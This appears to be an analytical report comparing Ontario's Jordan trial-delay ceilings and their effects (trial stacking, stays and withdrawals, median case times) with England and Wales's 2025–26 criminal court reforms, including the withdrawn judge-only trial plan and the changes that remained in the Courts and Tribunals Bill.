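Since November 2023 the Ontario Court of Justice has offered only trial dates that should let a case finish within 15 months of the charge. If the police charge someone on 1 January 2027, the court aims to set the trial date by 1 July 2027 and finish the trial by 1 April 2028, three months before the 18-month ceiling. In 29 places, lawyers also get 12 weeks for early preparation without coming to court.

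If no courtroom is free before April 2028, the court cannot simply schedule the trial for 2030, so it has to find more judges, move another case or book several trials for the same room. Lesley Pasquino of the Ontario Crown Attorneys' Association, which represents prosecutors, told CP24 (*A matter of public safety*, 2026) that a "stacking" policy introduced in 2023 puts four, five or six trials in one courtroom on the same day. Everyone turns up, and prosecutors then have to choose which cases to pursue and which to withdraw.

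This is an extreme form of the overbooking that English judges are trying to reduce. If half of all trials are ready on the day, as in England, a courtroom with five bookings will almost always have a trial to hear. But on about four days in five, at least one other trial will be ready with no courtroom to hear it. An English court would give that case a later date, but an Ontario court may have no date available before the ceiling.

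Canadians disagree about whether the ceilings are worth this harm. In December, Ebner (2025) reported in *About 10,000 Jordan cases thrown out annually* that the federal government and the three biggest provinces, including Ontario, had asked the Supreme Court for more leeway. Chief Justice Richard Wagner still defends the ceilings. In Law360 Canada's *Top judge backs Jordan juggernaut*, he argued that no case should ever end because of delay and that society should find the means to hold trials in time.

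The deadline also creates work, because lawyers argue about who caused the delay and whether it was exceptional. The Ontario Court of Justice stayed one large drugs case in 2023. After more than two years of argument about delay, the province's appeal court reversed the decision in December 2025 because the judge had misapplied the *Jordan* rules, according to Law360 Canada's *Decision in much delayed drug trial proves Jordan must be applied flexibly*.

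### Does it work?

The best official figures come from the Department of Justice Canada and run to March 2024. They cover completed adult cases, so they leave out those still waiting.

| Measure | Ontario, 2016–17 | Ontario, 2023–24 | Canada, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from first court appearance to final decision | 151 days | 229 days | 217 days |
| Share of cases that may have passed a *Jordan* ceiling | About 4% | 12% | 9% |
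| Share of those cases that ended in a stay or withdrawal | About 40% | 48% | 45% |

Ontario's typical case took about 50 per cent longer than seven years earlier, and slightly longer than the Canadian median. It took less time than the year before, when the median was 250 days.

In England and Wales, the median Crown Court case that finished in late 2025 took 181 days from charge, according to the Ministry of Justice. So the Crown Court looks faster than Ontario, even though Ontario's figure includes many minor cases of the sort that magistrates would hear. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different years and use different methods. Canadian statisticians leave out cases that finish within a week, which raises their median, but they count from the first court appearance instead of the charge, which lowers it. Still, these figures don't support the idea that Ontario is generally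 quicker.

Ontario probably does better with the slowest cases. About 88 per cent of its cases finished within the ceilings, while some people charged in England are waiting for trials in 2029 or 2030. But many of Ontario's cases end because prosecutors drop them. For crimes against the person, which range from assault to homicide, the share of charges withdrawn before trial rose from 33 per cent in 2015 to 48 per cent in 2025, according to CP24. Police laid about 23,000 more of these charges in 2025 than in 2015, but prosecutors withdrew about 20,000 more, so the number that went further rose by only about 3,000.

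A withdrawal can be a good decision, and Pasquino accepts that some follow a closer look at weak evidence and others are part of a fair settlement. Police in Ontario lay charges without a prosecutor's approval, whereas in England the Crown Prosecution Service makes the charging decision in most serious cases. Ontario prosecutors therefore withdraw some charges that English prosecutors would have stopped before they reached court. This does not explain why the withdrawal rate has risen so much. Pasquino blames the number of charges, a shortage of prosecutors and the growing volume of video and phone evidence. The prosecutors' association has an interest in this explanation because it wants more funding, but Ontario's courts have clearly come under more pressure.

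Nobody knows how many of these cases ended because of delay. The provincial government says judges stay less than 0.1 per cent of cases for delay, which would be fewer than 250 of the court's 250,000 cases a year. Yet in 2023–24, 6,402 Ontario cases ended in a stay or withdrawal after apparently passing a ceiling. Both figures may be right, since prosecutors can withdraw a case before a judge stays it, or withdraw it for reasons unrelated to delay.

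Ebner's figure of 10,000 "derailed" cases a year probably has the same problem. The federal count for 2023–24 was 9,532, but it includes withdrawals for any reason, and the department says there is no national count of stays caused by *Jordan*. The Government of Canada's *R v. Jordan*, a paper on how the ruling affects victims, identifies at least 268 sexual assault cases that judges have stayed for unreasonable delay since 2016. That is far fewer, but the complainants in those cases lost any chance of a verdict.

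Nicklas was much less enthusiastic than Lammy. In September 2025 she recalled that a year earlier she had described the criminal justice system as "in a state of crisis", with more people than ever in custody awaiting an outcome. She said "cultures of delay and inefficiencies continue to linger". Her court had also been studying how other provinces and Commonwealth countries schedule their cases.

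### What England could copy

The new building can't account for much of Ontario's recent improvement. The province's median fell by 8 per cent in the year after March 2023, when the courthouse opened, but Canada's fell by 7 per cent. The digital platform had not reached criminal cases.

Juries explain little of the difference in how long cases take between provinces or from year to year. No provincial court in Canada uses juries, yet the median case took 71 days in Prince Edward Island and 315 in Nova Scotia. Ontario's median rose from 151 to 229 days, although the court had no juries at either date. Judge-only trials may well be shorter than jury trials, but a court without juries can still become slow.

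There is better evidence that the deadline helped. Between 2016–17 and 2019–20, the share of Canadian cases that seemed to miss their deadline fell from 5.8 to 3.8 per cent, while the median case time rose slightly, from 169 to 177 days. This suggests that courts concentrated on their slowest cases and did little to speed up the typical one. The pandemic then wiped out the reduction in late cases.

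Copying the ceiling now would be dangerous for England and Wales. Thousands of Crown Court cases are already more than a year old, and many have trial dates far beyond 30 months. If judges had to stay these cases, the backlog would fall quickly, but thousands of complainants would never get a trial. Judges could instead adopt a target like Ontario's 15 months, without the automatic penalty. But the courts would still have no more courtrooms or judges, and people might ignore a target with no penalty.

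Ontario is also spending heavily to meet its deadlines. Its government says it will have invested more than C$500 million by 2027–28, including money for up to 52 new judges and nearly 700 prosecutors, victim support workers and court staff. Department of Justice Canada figures do not yet reflect most of this spending, so Ontario may look better in a few years.

Digital files would not have helped in the case of a Toronto teenager accused of killing a cat, which collapsed in January 2026. Neighbours had given the police photos and videos, but the police lost track of photos and witness statements, and the judge threw out the remaining charges.

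### The rise and fall of the judge-only plan

Leveson had recommended that a judge and two magistrates, instead of a jury, try Crown Court cases with a likely sentence of three years or less. In December 2025 Lammy went further and proposed a judge alone, in a new division he called "swift courts". The judge would explain the verdict in open court, which a jury never does. About three-quarters of Crown Court trials would still have a jury.

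Lammy argued that there was no automatic right to a jury, and that Margaret Thatcher's government had also ended jury trials for some offences. He pointed out that jury trials take twice as long as they did 25 years ago. The Law Gazette reported that on the day of the speech he also criticised lawyers' "small-c conservatism".

Lammy said that Leveson's review predicted a time saving of at least 20 per cent and that Leveson himself expected much more. A judge sitting alone does not have to choose a jury, explain the law to it or wait for it to agree, but would spend some of the time saved preparing reasons for the verdict. The Crown Court never tried the new procedure, so the 20 per cent remained a prediction. The Ontario Court of Justice could not have tested it either, because it has no jury trials for comparison. Ontario's Superior Court, which holds trials with and without juries, would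 have been more useful to visit.

The estimate matters less than the argument over it might suggest. Jury trials take up 64 per cent of the Crown Court's hearing time. If judges sitting alone had heard a quarter of these trials, and each had been 20 per cent shorter, the court would have saved about 3 per cent of its time, or some 3,600 of the 113,000 days it expected to sit in 2026–27. The ministry's estimate of about 5,000 days implies that each trial would have been roughly a quarter shorter. Both figures are probably too high, because trials for less serious offences already tend to be shorter than average.

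The barristers' organisations and JUSTICE opposed the plan throughout. At the Bill's second reading on 10 March 2026, the Commons rejected an amendment intended to stop it, according to *Courts and Tribunals Bill: Second Reading*, a page on the website of the MP Valerie Vaz. The plan had therefore not been stopped when Norris replaced Lammy in July.

On 4 October Norris withdrew the plan. According to the Ministry of Justice, he said he had "heard the strength of feeling". His other reason was that the plan was complicated and would have delayed the remaining reforms. Saving a few thousand days was perhaps not worth a long fight in Parliament.

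The Bar Council welcomed the decision, according to Family Law's *Bar Council hails government decision to scrap jury trial plans*. Scottish Legal News' *Westminster’s Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials* reports that the Commons Justice Committee also welcomed it, but warned that ministers still had to show that the magistrates' courts could expand enough.

### What stayed in the Bill

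Four structural changes to the criminal courts remained, according to JUSTICE's *Government's Criminal Court Reforms*.

| Matter | Before the Bill | Under the Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Where an either-way case is heard | The defendant can insist on the Crown Court | The court decides |
| Longest prison sentence magistrates can pass | 12 months | 18 or 24 months, which ministers would set by later regulations |
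| Appeals from the magistrates to the Crown Court | Automatic right to a full rehearing | Only with permission, and only on the issues the permission covers |
| Long, technical fraud and financial trials | Jury | A judge alone |

The last of these is close to what Leveson proposed for complex fraud. The government argues that such trials can take jurors away from work and family for months. The first goes well beyond Leveson, because the Bill ends the defendant's choice for every either-way offence, while he would have ended it only for offences with a maximum sentence of two years or less.

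These changes would still make England and Wales more like Ontario, because they move cases from a court with juries to a lower court without them. JUSTICE doubts that the magistrates' courts can absorb the work, even though the government has raised their funded sitting days this year by about 10 per cent from 114,000. That increase only matches the low end of the Institute for Government's estimate of the extra demand, so it leaves little capacity to reduce the backlog those courts already have.

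The permission stage would make magistrates' mistakes harder to correct just as their powers grow. Currently, a convicted defendant who appeals gets a second hearing of the whole case. The change would save the Crown Court some time, but people without a lawyer may struggle to explain in writing why they deserve an appeal.

Norris also promised a legal duty to consider how the structural reforms affect ethnic minorities and other groups, with an independent reviewer in charge. Lammy, who once led a government review of how the justice system treats ethnic minorities, had acknowledged in February that outcomes still differed between groups.

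The Bill finished its Commons stages on 13 October, according to UK Parliament. The Lords gave it a second reading on 27 October, examined it in committee on 10 and 16 November, and debated it at report stage on 1 December. It still needed a third reading in the Lords, and the Commons would have to agree to any changes the Lords made, so defendants in either-way cases could still choose a jury in early December.
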